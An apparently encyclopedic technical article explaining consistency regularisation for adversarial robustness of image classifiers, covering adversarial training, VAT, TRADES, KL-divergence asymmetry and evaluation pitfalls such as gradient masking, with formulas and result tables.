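# Consistency regularisation as a defence against adversarial examples in image classification

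## What adversarial training is and what a consistency term adds

Consistency regularisation is a family of training methods that penalise a model for giving different outputs on two versions of the same input. In image classification, it serves as a defence against adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has changed slightly to make the classifier err. The two versions are then the original image, called a clean example, and its adversarial copy. Developers usually combine this penalty with adversarial training, in which they repeatedly attack the model during training and train it on the attacked images.

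Undefended classifiers fail badly against such attacks. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed each pixel in images of handwritten digits by up to a quarter of the brightness range, which leaves the digits easy for a person to read. A neural network that made very few mistakes on the original digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered ones, with an average confidence of 97.6%. In photographs, even changes too small to see can cause misclassification.

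### From image to probabilities

A neural-network classifier is a chain of layers. An image enters as a list of numbers: 3,072 of them for a 32-by-32 colour image from CIFAR-10, the usual benchmark in this field. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before, and the activations of any layer before the final output are features. The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit $z_i$. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

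$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier chooses the class with the highest probability. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 5 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Multiplying every logit by ten keeps the same decision but raises the top probability above 0.9999. Two classifiers can therefore make identical decisions with very different logits, which matters both for attacks and for choosing what the consistency term compares.

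Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label $y$. The loss is near zero when $p_y$ is near one and grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero.

### The attacker's budget

Robustness is only meaningful relative to a limit on the attacker, who could otherwise replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the attacker may make, usually to any single pixel value. The standard budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which means that each of an image's 3,072 values may change by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Most evaluations also assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's weights and can compute its gradients.

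The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for each pixel value, which direction of change raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, moves every value by the full budget in that direction, in a single step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\big)$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that adversarial perturbations succeed because networks behave in a largely linear way. Suppose a single unit computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$. If every input moves by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction, the sum moves by $\epsilon m n$. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

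Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. After each one it recomputes the gradient, and it moves the image back inside the budget whenever a step has left it:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\epsilon$ is the projection back into the budget. The search normally starts from a random point near the clean image.

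### Training against the attack

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula, which became the standard statement of adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the permitted change $\delta$ that increases the loss most for the current weights $\theta$. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights so that even this worst case has a low loss. In practice the two alternate. For each batch of images, the training program runs PGD against the current network and updates the weights on the resulting adversarial examples. The attack then starts afresh on the next batch, using the new weights.

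Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way with seven PGD steps per image. Its clean accuracy, the share of unattacked test images it classified correctly, was 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy, the share it still classified correctly under attack, was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. The network and budget were the same each time, so a robust accuracy means little unless the attack is specified. Training on a weak attack can also fail to protect against a stronger one. At larger budgets, networks they trained on FGSM examples overfitted to that narrow set of perturbations and showed no robustness to PGD.

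### Why the test has to be strong

Gradient-based attacks fail when a model's gradients are misleading, even if many adversarial examples still exist. This is called gradient masking. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) described it and showed how to get around it by training a substitute model, attacking the substitute, and using the resulting images against the target.

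Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other one partially. PGD adversarial training was among the defences that held, at 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also listed signs that an evaluation is flawed: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, an attack without gradients beats one with them, random search finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, or perturbations of unlimited size do not reduce accuracy to zero.

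The scale of the logits alone can cause gradient masking. When the correct class has a probability extremely close to one, the gradient of the cross-entropy rounds to zero and PGD cannot find a direction in which to change the image. Croce and Hein (2020) demonstrated this in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, using a published CIFAR-10 defence whose gradients were zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the defence's logits by a constant changes none of its decisions, but it made PGD work again and revealed a much lower robust accuracy.

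Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one maximising the cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it is hard to block by masking them. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 published classifiers and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for nearly all of them, by more than ten percentage points in 13 cases.

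AutoAttack is still the usual test of robustness. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of what robustness costs in clean accuracy, takes its robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an undefended network on the leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' method reaches 44.04% robust accuracy, and the best entry, which was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, reaches 73.71%.

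### Adding a penalty for disagreement

The min-max objective asks for the correct label on $x'$. It never compares the network's output on $x'$ with its output on $x$. The defences in this family add that comparison:

$$L\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \cdot D\big(g(x), g(x')\big)$$

The first part is the classification loss. The second is the consistency term, in which $g$ is the output of some chosen layer, $D$ is a measure of distance and $\lambda$ sets how much disagreement costs. (Some methods compute the classification loss on $x'$, or on both images.)

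Adversarial training already rewards stability to some degree, as Helland and VanHoudnos, in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, show with a first-order approximation. For a small per-pixel budget,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta), y\big) \approx L\big(f(x), y\big) + \epsilon \, \big\| \nabla_x L(f(x), y) \big\|_1$$

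The right-hand side is an ordinary loss on the clean image, which determines where the boundary between classes goes, plus a penalty on how steeply the loss changes around that image. In the min-max objective, the budget fixes the balance between the two. A separate consistency term gives stability its own adjustable weight and lets developers choose exactly what should stay stable.

Methods in the family differ mainly in three design choices. One is which layer's outputs to compare. If two images produce identical features at some layer, everything computed from those features is identical too, but the same probabilities can come from different logits, and the same logits from different features. Requiring features to match is therefore stricter than requiring logits or probabilities to match. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) argues that robustness requires a stable prediction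 but not a stable internal representation, and that the representation should shift in proportion to the perturbation as long as the label stays the same. Its consistency term instead compares the prediction for a blend of two attacked, differently augmented copies of an image with the blend of the predictions for the two augmented copies before the attack.

Another choice is the distance. Squared differences are common for features and logits. For probabilities the usual measure is the KL divergence,

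$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

which is zero only when the two distributions match. It is asymmetric. With $p = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $q = (0.6, 0.4)$ it comes to about 0.23 in one direction and 0.31 in the other, so a method has to specify which image's output comes first.

The last choice is the loss that the attacker maximises to find $x'$. *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps this loss separate from the training loss in its general algorithm, since the two need not match. The attacker can maximise the cross-entropy against the correct label, as in ordinary PGD, or the disagreement between the clean and adversarial outputs. TRADES, one of the best-known methods of this kind, maximises the disagreement. The version in *SORA* (2026) runs ten PGD steps on the KL divergence between the two outputs. At the clean image this divergence is zero,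 its lowest possible value, so the gradient is also zero and the search needs a little random noise to get started.

### Agreement is not correctness

The consistency term has to be combined with a classification loss, because a model can minimise it without being accurate. A classifier that outputs "cat" with certainty for every image has a consistency term of exactly zero, since no attack can change its output. On the CIFAR-10 test set, which contains equal numbers of images from ten classes, its clean and robust accuracy are both 10%.

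Training can drift towards this solution in practice. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks under PGD training predicted one fixed class for every image, even though ordinary training could make the same networks accurate. For TRADES with two classes, Helland and VanHoudnos note that the classifier tends towards a constant answer as the weight on the consistency term grows without bound, and towards the best possible classifier of clean images as the weight goes to zero. Useful weights lie between these extremes.

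A model can also be consistently wrong. If it assigns a photograph of a dog a 95% probability of being a cat, and does the same for the adversarial copy, the consistency term is again zero. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness*, by Bai, Luo and colleagues, counts this as a weakness of TRADES, whose penalty pulls the two outputs together whether or not the model classifies the clean image correctly. To address this, a later method, MART, puts more weight on images for which the model gives the correct class a low probability.

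The two parts of the objective complement each other. If a classifier labels $x$ correctly, and its label stays the same under every perturbation within the budget, then it is correct on every $x'$ the attacker can reach. Training only approximates the second condition, because it penalises disagreement only at the points its own attack finds.

### Origins in random perturbation

Similar consistency terms are also used in training without an attacker. *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Laine and Aila, 2016) proposed the Π-model for semi-supervised learning, where only some of the training images have labels. It passes each image through the network twice, with different random shifts and flips and different parts of the network randomly switched off. The loss is the cross-entropy on the labelled images plus a weighted squared difference between the two predictions on all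 images. With 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10, this cut the test error from 34.85% to 12.36%. Laine and Aila had to raise the weight slowly from zero over the first 80 passes through the data. When it rose too fast, the network easily got stuck without learning to classify meaningfully, much like the classifier that always outputs "cat".

Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, addressed a more practical problem, that compressing or cropping a picture could noticeably change a network's output. In one example, the score for "fox" was 27% in one video frame and 63% in an almost identical one. Their objective already has the general form above, with Gaussian noise in place of an attack. It compares features by Euclidean distance and class probabilities by a cross-entropy that they describe as a KL divergence. They applied the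 main task's loss only to the clean image because training on noisy copies as ordinary examples had lowered the score on an image-ranking task, from 7,312 without noise to 5,065 at the strongest setting. In later ImageNet experiments, Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, found that the method matched or beat data augmentation for specific transformations and was more robust to distortions absent from training.

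Training on random noise gives little protection against an attacker, though. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on two kinds of random noise with the same per-pixel limit as their FGSM attack, and the networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error to 17.9%. The effects of random changes mostly cancel out across thousands of pixels, whereas an attacker chooses each change to push the classifier towards a mistake.

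As in semi-supervised learning, the consistency term needs no labels. It compares two outputs of the same network and assumes only that a small change to an image leaves its true class unchanged. The attack needs no label either if it maximises the disagreement between the two outputs instead of the cross-entropy against $y$. Unlabelled images can then contribute fully to the consistency term, while the classification loss still depends on labelled ones.

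The usual benchmark, CIFAR-10, has plenty of labelled training images. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000, exactly 5,000 for each of the ten classes. The related CIFAR-100 has 500 per class. Laine and Aila used 4,000 labels, or 400 per class. In a few-shot task, where the classifier has to learn new classes from a handful of examples, there are often only one or five labelled images per class.

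## Agreement between predicted probabilities in VAT and TRADES

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) and TRADES both use the KL divergence between the clean and adversarial class probabilities as their consistency term, and in both the attack maximises that divergence. VAT came first and was designed to learn from unlabelled images. TRADES applied the same kind of penalty as a defence, and researchers still use it as a standard baseline.

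### The label-free objective of VAT

In ordinary adversarial training, the attack lowers the probability of the correct class, so someone must have labelled the image. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, put the network's own current prediction in place of the label. With $\hat\theta$ as the current weights, VAT looks for the small change $r$ that takes the predicted probabilities furthest from their present values:

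$$r_{\text{vadv}} = \arg\max_{\|r\|_2 \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|x,\hat\theta)\,\|\,p(\cdot|x+r,\hat\theta)\big)$$

VAT uses the model's current prediction as a "virtual" label, which gives the method its name. Its budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole change to the image, not the change to each pixel value.

The training loss is the cross-entropy on the $N_l$ labelled images plus the average divergence over all images, including the $N_u$ unlabelled ones:

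$$\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{\text{labelled}} -\log p(y|x,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{N_l+N_u}\sum_{\text{all}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot|x,\hat\theta)\,\|\,p(\cdot|x+r_{\text{vadv}},\theta)\big)$$

The hat on the first $\theta$ marks the clean prediction as a constant, so the consistency term only pulls the perturbed prediction towards the clean one. TRADES also pulls the clean prediction towards the perturbed one.

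Miyato and colleagues justify the virtual label by arguing that the network's predictions should be close to the truth when labelled examples are plentiful. The argument is weaker when labels are few, since the network may spread a wrong prediction to an image's neighbours as readily as a right one. The method still worked well in their two-dimensional demonstration, which used 8 labelled points and 1,000 unlabelled ones. Early in training, the boundary between the classes ran through clusters of points. The penalty was highest there and gradually pushed the boundary into the gaps between clusters, so each cluster took the label of the few labelled points inside it.

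### Finding the direction of greatest change

The gradient of the divergence is zero at $r=0$, so VAT finds its direction from the curvature instead. Close to the clean image,

$$\mathrm{KL}(r) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, r^{\top} H r$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence with respect to the pixel values. Among all changes of length $\epsilon$, the one that makes this expression largest points along the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue.

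For a CIFAR-10 image, $H$ has 3,072 rows and columns, or more than nine million entries, and finding its eigenvectors for every image in every batch would be far too slow. VAT approximates the top eigenvector by power iteration, without ever computing $H$:

1. Draw a random direction $d$ of length one.
2. Compute the gradient of the divergence at the point $r = \xi d$, where $\xi$ is tiny ($10^{-6}$ in the experiments). Since the gradient at zero vanishes, this one is approximately $\xi H d$.
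3. Rescale the result to length one and use it as the new $d$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 if needed, then set $r_{\text{vadv}} = \epsilon d$.

Each multiplication by $H$ multiplies the component of $d$ along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue soon dominates. Suppose there are two eigenvectors, with eigenvalues 10 and 1, and the random starting vector is $(0.6, 0.8)$ in those directions. Multiplying by $H$ gives $(6, 0.8)$, and rescaling gives about $(0.99, 0.13)$. This single step reduces the angle between $d$ and the most sensitive direction from 53 degrees to less than 8.

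One iteration was also enough in practice. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the test error was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. Miyato and colleagues infer that the largest eigenvalue was much bigger than the next, and warn that this may not hold for other data or networks. With one iteration, VAT takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training. Under the approximation, the penalty for small budgets is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\alpha\epsilon^2\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue. Changing $\alpha$ or $\epsilon$ therefore only scales the penalty, which explains why they could fix $\alpha$ at 1 and tune only $\epsilon$.

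A recent defence reaches the same direction by another route. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*, start from the fact that the curvature of the KL divergence at the clean image is the Fisher information matrix,

$$F(x) = \sum_k p_k \,\nabla_x \log p_k \,(\nabla_x \log p_k)^{\top}$$

Because this matrix is a sum over classes, its top eigenvector can be computed from a matrix with one row and column per class, which is ten by ten for CIFAR-10. This avoids the random start and the iteration but requires one gradient per class. Wei and colleagues then train on the resulting images with ordinary cross-entropy, so they use disagreement between predictions to construct the attack but have no consistency term in their loss.

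Both methods are limited as attacks because the quadratic approximation gives $r$ and $-r$ the same value, even though one may do much more damage, and is accurate only near the clean image. A multi-step attack that recomputes the gradient at each step can do better at the perturbation budgets used in real evaluations.

### VAT as a semi-supervised method

Miyato and colleagues mainly wanted a lower test error on clean images. To check that the choice of direction mattered, they trained a control that applied the same penalty to random directions. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and no data augmentation, the control had a test error of 18.56%, compared with 14.87% for VAT. With a larger network and random shifts and flips, VAT's error was 11.36%, compared with 12.36% for Laine and Aila's Π-model. Adding a term that rewarded confident predictions lowered VAT's error to 10.55%. VAT also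 reduced the error from 6.67% to 5.81% when all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images were labelled.

They also tested robustness, but only against perturbations generated by VAT's own approximation. On perturbed images that people could still recognise, the VAT-trained network made far fewer mistakes than one trained without VAT. The experiment did not include PGD, so it did not measure robustness to an attacker who takes many steps. They chose $\epsilon$ for accuracy on held-out images, not for robustness to an attacker, and on CIFAR-10 the best value produced perturbed images "on the verge of total corruption".

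### How TRADES turns robust error into disagreement

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived a similar penalty from a theorem about robustness. They begin with two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, and a network that produces one score $f(x)$ whose sign is the decision. The natural error is the share of clean inputs with the wrong sign. The robust error is the share for which some $x'$ within the budget has the wrong sign. An input can count towards the robust error in two ways: the network already misclassifies it, or the network classifies it correctly but it lies close enough to the decision boundary for the attacker to push it across. No input belongs to both groups. Calling the share in the second group the boundary error gives

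$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

If a classifier gets 15 of 100 images wrong and the attacker can make it misclassify another 28, the natural error is 15%, the boundary error is 28% and the robust error is 43%.

Training cannot minimise these quantities directly because a count of errors has no useful gradient. The usual solution is to minimise a surrogate, a smoother function $\phi$ that is large when the decision is wrong. For example, the hinge loss $\phi(a) = \max(0, 1-a)$ replaces the natural error when applied to $f(x)y$, which is positive exactly when the decision is right.

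The boundary error is at most the average, over all inputs $x$, of the largest hinge loss of $f(x)f(x')$ for any $x'$ within the attacker's budget. If the attacker can move $x$ across the boundary, some $x'$ within the budget makes the product zero or negative, so its hinge loss is at least 1. If the attacker cannot, the hinge loss is still at least 0. This term doesn't need the label $y$, because the boundary error only concerns inputs that the network already classifies correctly, and for those inputs agreeing with the clean prediction is the same as being right.

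Together the two steps give the theorem:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal{R}_\phi(f) - \mathcal{R}^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} \phi\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}(f)$ is the robust error, $\mathcal{R}^*_{\text{nat}}$ is the lowest natural error any classifier can achieve, $\mathcal{R}_\phi$ is the average surrogate loss on clean inputs and $\mathcal{R}^*_\phi$ is its lowest possible value. The function $\psi^{-1}$ converts excess surrogate loss into excess error, and for the hinge loss it is the identity. The constant $\lambda$ can be any positive number.

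For several classes, Zhang and colleagues replaced $\phi$ with a multi-class loss. In the form that later papers use, with $\beta = 1/\lambda$, the TRADES objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\log p_y(x) + \beta \max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\Big]$$

The original paper gives cross-entropy as an example of a suitable loss for both terms. The cross-entropy between the clean and adversarial predictions equals their KL divergence plus the entropy of the clean prediction, which measures how uncertain that prediction is. The attack cannot alter the clean prediction, so it finds the same $x'$ with either loss. In training, though, cross-entropy, unlike the KL divergence, would also reward confident clean predictions.

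To see the sizes involved, take an image whose correct class is the first of three. Its clean probabilities are $p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.10)$, and the attack changes them to $q = (0.40, 0.50, 0.10)$, which flips the decision. The clean loss is $-\log 0.70 \approx 0.357$. The divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = 0.70\log\tfrac{0.70}{0.40} + 0.20\log\tfrac{0.20}{0.50} + 0.10\log\tfrac{0.10}{0.10} \approx 0.392 - 0.183 + 0 \approx 0.208$$

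At $\beta = 6$, the usual weight on CIFAR-10, the consistency term adds about 1.25, for a total loss of 1.61. More than three quarters of the loss on this image therefore comes from disagreement between the clean and adversarial predictions. Ordinary adversarial training does not use the clean prediction, and its loss would be $-\log 0.40 \approx 0.916$.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem holds for any two-class classifier and any distribution of data. Zhang and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, showing that the two sides of the inequality are almost equal for some distributions and classifiers, so no tighter bound of this form could hold in general. When they compared the two sides on the task of telling handwritten 1s from 3s, the difference was less than 0.007. This was an easy case, since the classifiers kept more than 99% accuracy under attack.

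The guarantee does not extend to the TRADES objective. Zhang and colleagues left out $\psi^{-1}$ to simplify the implementation and relied on $\lambda$ to compensate roughly. They describe the extension to more than two classes as a heuristic. The theorem also concerns averages over the whole distribution, whereas training uses a finite sample.

Computing the maximum is a more serious problem, because the theorem requires the worst $x'$ within the budget and PGD isn't guaranteed to find it. The value PGD reaches is only a lower bound on the true maximum, so the computed loss may be lower than the robust error it should bound. If the network's gradients don't lead PGD towards the worst $x'$, that value can be far below the true maximum.

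A step in the two-class derivation also fails with the KL divergence. In that derivation, the consistency term is at least 1 whenever the prediction crosses the decision boundary. A change from $(0.51, 0.49)$ to $(0.49, 0.51)$ crosses the boundary, but its KL divergence is only 0.0008. No fixed $\beta$ corrects this, because the divergence can be arbitrarily small when both predictions are close to an even split. A low consistency term therefore means that the probabilities are stable, but the predicted class may still change for images on which the network is undecided.

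### The original results on CIFAR-10

For each batch, TRADES adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every image and then takes ten PGD steps that increase the disagreement. It then updates the network's weights using both terms of the loss. Zhang and colleagues limited perturbations to 0.031, just under 8/255, and used steps of 0.007, batches of 128 images and 100 passes through the data.

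They first varied the weight on a small network, ResNet-18. As $\beta$ rose from 0.1 to 5, robust accuracy under 20 PGD steps rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. The returns diminished. Going from 3 to 5 added one percentage point of robust accuracy and cost two of clean accuracy. (Whether some such cost is unavoidable is a separate dispute.)

The main comparison used the larger architecture of Mądry and colleagues. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the accuracies. They underestimate the boundary error, since a stronger attack would change the predicted class of more images.

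| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD, 20 steps) | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.30% | 47.04% | 12.70% | 40.26% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64% | 49.14% | 11.36% | 39.50% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 15.08% | 28.31% |

Raising $\beta$ from 1 to 6 made the network misclassify about 4 more clean images in every 100 but protected 11 others that the attacker could previously flip, which is the trade-off the decomposition describes. Part of TRADES's lead over PGD adversarial training may instead come from when training stopped, which can produce similar gains.

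Zhang and colleagues ran several checks on these figures. Increasing the attack from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered the robust accuracy at $\beta = 6$ only from 56.61% to 56.43%. TRADES had a higher accuracy, 70.14%, on images crafted against Mądry and colleagues' network, as expected if the white-box attack was working properly. Zhang and colleagues also retrained a network with the stability method of Zheng and colleagues, which compares a clean image with a randomly noisy copy. This network had 94.64% clean accuracy but 0.15% robust accuracy, so the TRADES result depended on searching for a bad $x'$.

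An entry based on TRADES placed first among about 2,000 submissions to the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. Attackers saw only the predicted labels, and on average they needed perturbations 11.41% larger to fool this entry than to fool the runner-up.

### Runs in which PGD overstates robustness

These checks predate AutoAttack and provide little evidence about other settings of the method. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks with TRADES on CIFAR-100 at $\beta = 3$, varying only the random seed. Most runs had similar accuracy under PGD. One typical network had a robust accuracy of 24.4% under ten-step PGD and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.7% under PGD but only 10.4% under AutoAttack.

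The gradient-free Square Attack caused most of the second network's loss of accuracy. On its own, it reduced accuracy to 12.2%, which is a clear sign of gradient masking. Anyone who picks the best saved network by PGD accuracy will also choose the defective one, because its PGD score is inflated.

Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if its PGD accuracy exceeded its accuracy under Square Attack by at least eight percentage points. The weight $\beta$ had the strongest influence. On CIFAR-100, with a learning rate of 0.1 and ten runs per setting, the counts were:

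| β | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

With batches of 128 and $\beta = 3$, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 also reduced instability, from ten unstable runs to none. Instability was more common on datasets with more classes. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 256, one run in six was unstable at $\beta = 1$ and none at 3 or 6. Reducing the learning rate during training, as most researchers do, did not prevent instability at the lowest weight. All three such runs at $\beta = 1$ on CIFAR-100 were unstable, with an average accuracy of 28.8% under PGD and 4.8% under AutoAttack.

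To detect the problem during training, Li and colleagues used a quantity called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC):

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x') = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \big\langle x + \delta - x',\; \nabla L(x') \big\rangle$$

This measure estimates how much further the attack could raise the loss by moving from $x'$ to another point within the budget. A value near zero means PGD has converged. In unstable runs, the value jumped within a single pass through the data, while PGD accuracy barely changed.

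At the same moment, accuracy on the adversarial training images caught up with accuracy on the clean ones and sometimes overtook it, because the perturbations had started to help the network. Training on single-step attacks can fail in a similar way. *SORA* documents that accuracy on FGSM examples can exceed clean accuracy while accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero. Li and colleagues conclude that the network overfits to the particular attack that TRADES uses. They blame the consistency term, because its gradient spiked in the affected batches while the gradient of the classification loss stayed steady. The timing is consistent with this explanation, but the evidence comes from a close study of one run. It is also unclear why, if the consistency term is the cause, giving it less weight makes the problem more common, which is their other main finding.

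Some unstable runs recovered on their own, with a brief dip in clean accuracy and a large update to the weights. Li and colleagues therefore check the FOSC after each pass through the data. If it exceeds a threshold, they add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next pass to force a similarly large update. They never select a network saved while the FOSC was high.

With the remedy, runs that had averaged 12.9% accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 20.0%, about the same as the 20.1% for ordinary stable TRADES runs. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), a common addition that also perturbs the network's weights during training, did not prevent the instability.

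Li and colleagues advise against trusting TRADES without their fix as a baseline for problems with many classes. Their counts support a narrower warning, since the failure was rare at the usual $\beta = 6$ and AutoAttack exposes it when it occurs. The risk is greatest when a researcher lowers $\beta$ to gain clean accuracy and then tests the model only with PGD.

### Which prediction moves

The asymmetry of the KL divergence affects its gradient as well as its value.

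Putting the attacked prediction first changes the divergence only slightly in the worked example, from 0.208 to 0.234, so at $\beta = 6$ the term would add 1.41 instead of 1.25. The difference grows with stronger attacks. If the attack drives the probabilities to $(0.01, 0.98, 0.01)$, the divergence is 2.89 with the clean prediction first and 1.49 with the attacked one first. With the clean prediction first, as is normal in TRADES, the divergence grows without limit as the attack pushes the probability of a class that was likely under the clean prediction towards zero. With the attacked prediction first, it cannot exceed $-\log$ of the smallest clean probability, here 2.30. Zhang and colleagues allow either order. Some methods for few-shot tasks use the sum of the two, the symmetric KL divergence, which is 0.443 in the original example.

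The gradients show what training does with the disagreement. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, work them out for the clean-first order. Let $z$ be the clean logits and $z'$ the adversarial ones. Then

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z'_j} = q_j - p_j, \qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_j} = \sum_k p_j p_k \big[(z_j - z_k) - (z'_j - z'_k)\big]$$

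In the example, the gradient on the adversarial logits is $(-0.30, 0.30, 0)$. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the adversarial logit of the correct class and lowers that of the wrong one. The gradient on the clean logits is about $(0.25, -0.22, -0.02)$, so training lowers the clean probability of the correct class. Both changes bring the two predictions closer together.

The classification loss opposes this, with a gradient of $(-0.30, 0.20, 0.10)$ on the clean logits. At $\beta = 1$ the correct class's logit still rises, because $-0.30 + 0.25$ is negative. At $\beta = 6$ the consistency term contributes about 1.47, which far outweighs the $-0.30$, so the logit falls. Taken alone, this image would then push its own clean prediction towards the mistaken one, although the actual update mixes the effects of both images because they share the same weights. This is a reason why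 clean accuracy falls as $\beta$ rises. VAT avoids this pull because it holds the clean prediction constant.

The strength of the pull depends on the network's confidence, because the weights $p_j p_k$ shrink when one class has nearly all the probability. If the clean prediction had been $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$ and the attacked prediction had stayed the same, the gradient on the correct class would have a magnitude of 0.58 on the adversarial side and only 0.08 on the clean side.

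Cui and colleagues show that another loss has exactly the same gradients:

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{j,k} p_j p_k \big[(z_j - z_k) - (z'_j - z'_k)\big]^2 \;-\; \sum_j p_j \log q_j$$

The decoupled KL loss splits the KL divergence into two parts. In the first, training holds the weights $p_j p_k$ and the adversarial logits constant, so it changes only the clean logits. In the second, it holds the clean probabilities $p$ constant and changes only the adversarial logits. VAT's penalty corresponds to the second part alone.

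Separating the parts allows each to be changed individually. Cui and colleagues made three changes, which together give their generalised KL loss. They let the squared part move the adversarial logits as well as the clean ones. They evened out the weights by raising them to a power below one. They also computed the weights from the average prediction for the image's true class instead of the prediction for that image, because on a hard image the network may assign most of the probability to the wrong class. This last change makes the consistency term depend on the label, so unlike VAT's, it cannot be used on unlabelled data.

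They tested the changes one at a time on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, using a strengthened version of TRADES that includes AWP and a budget that grows during training:

| Consistency loss | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| Decoupled KL, unchanged | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| With gradients on both sides | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| With evened-out weights as well | 64.15% | 31.70% |
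| With class-average weights as well | 65.76% | 31.91% |

The first two rows should be identical in theory, so the small difference between them indicates how much results vary by chance. Making the gradients symmetric improved robust accuracy by about the same small amount, so the asymmetry seems to have done this defence little harm. Evening out the weights produced nearly all the robustness gain, while the class averages mostly improved clean accuracy. Tuning also mattered, as changing only the weight of the squared part moved robust accuracy between 31.3% and 31.9%.

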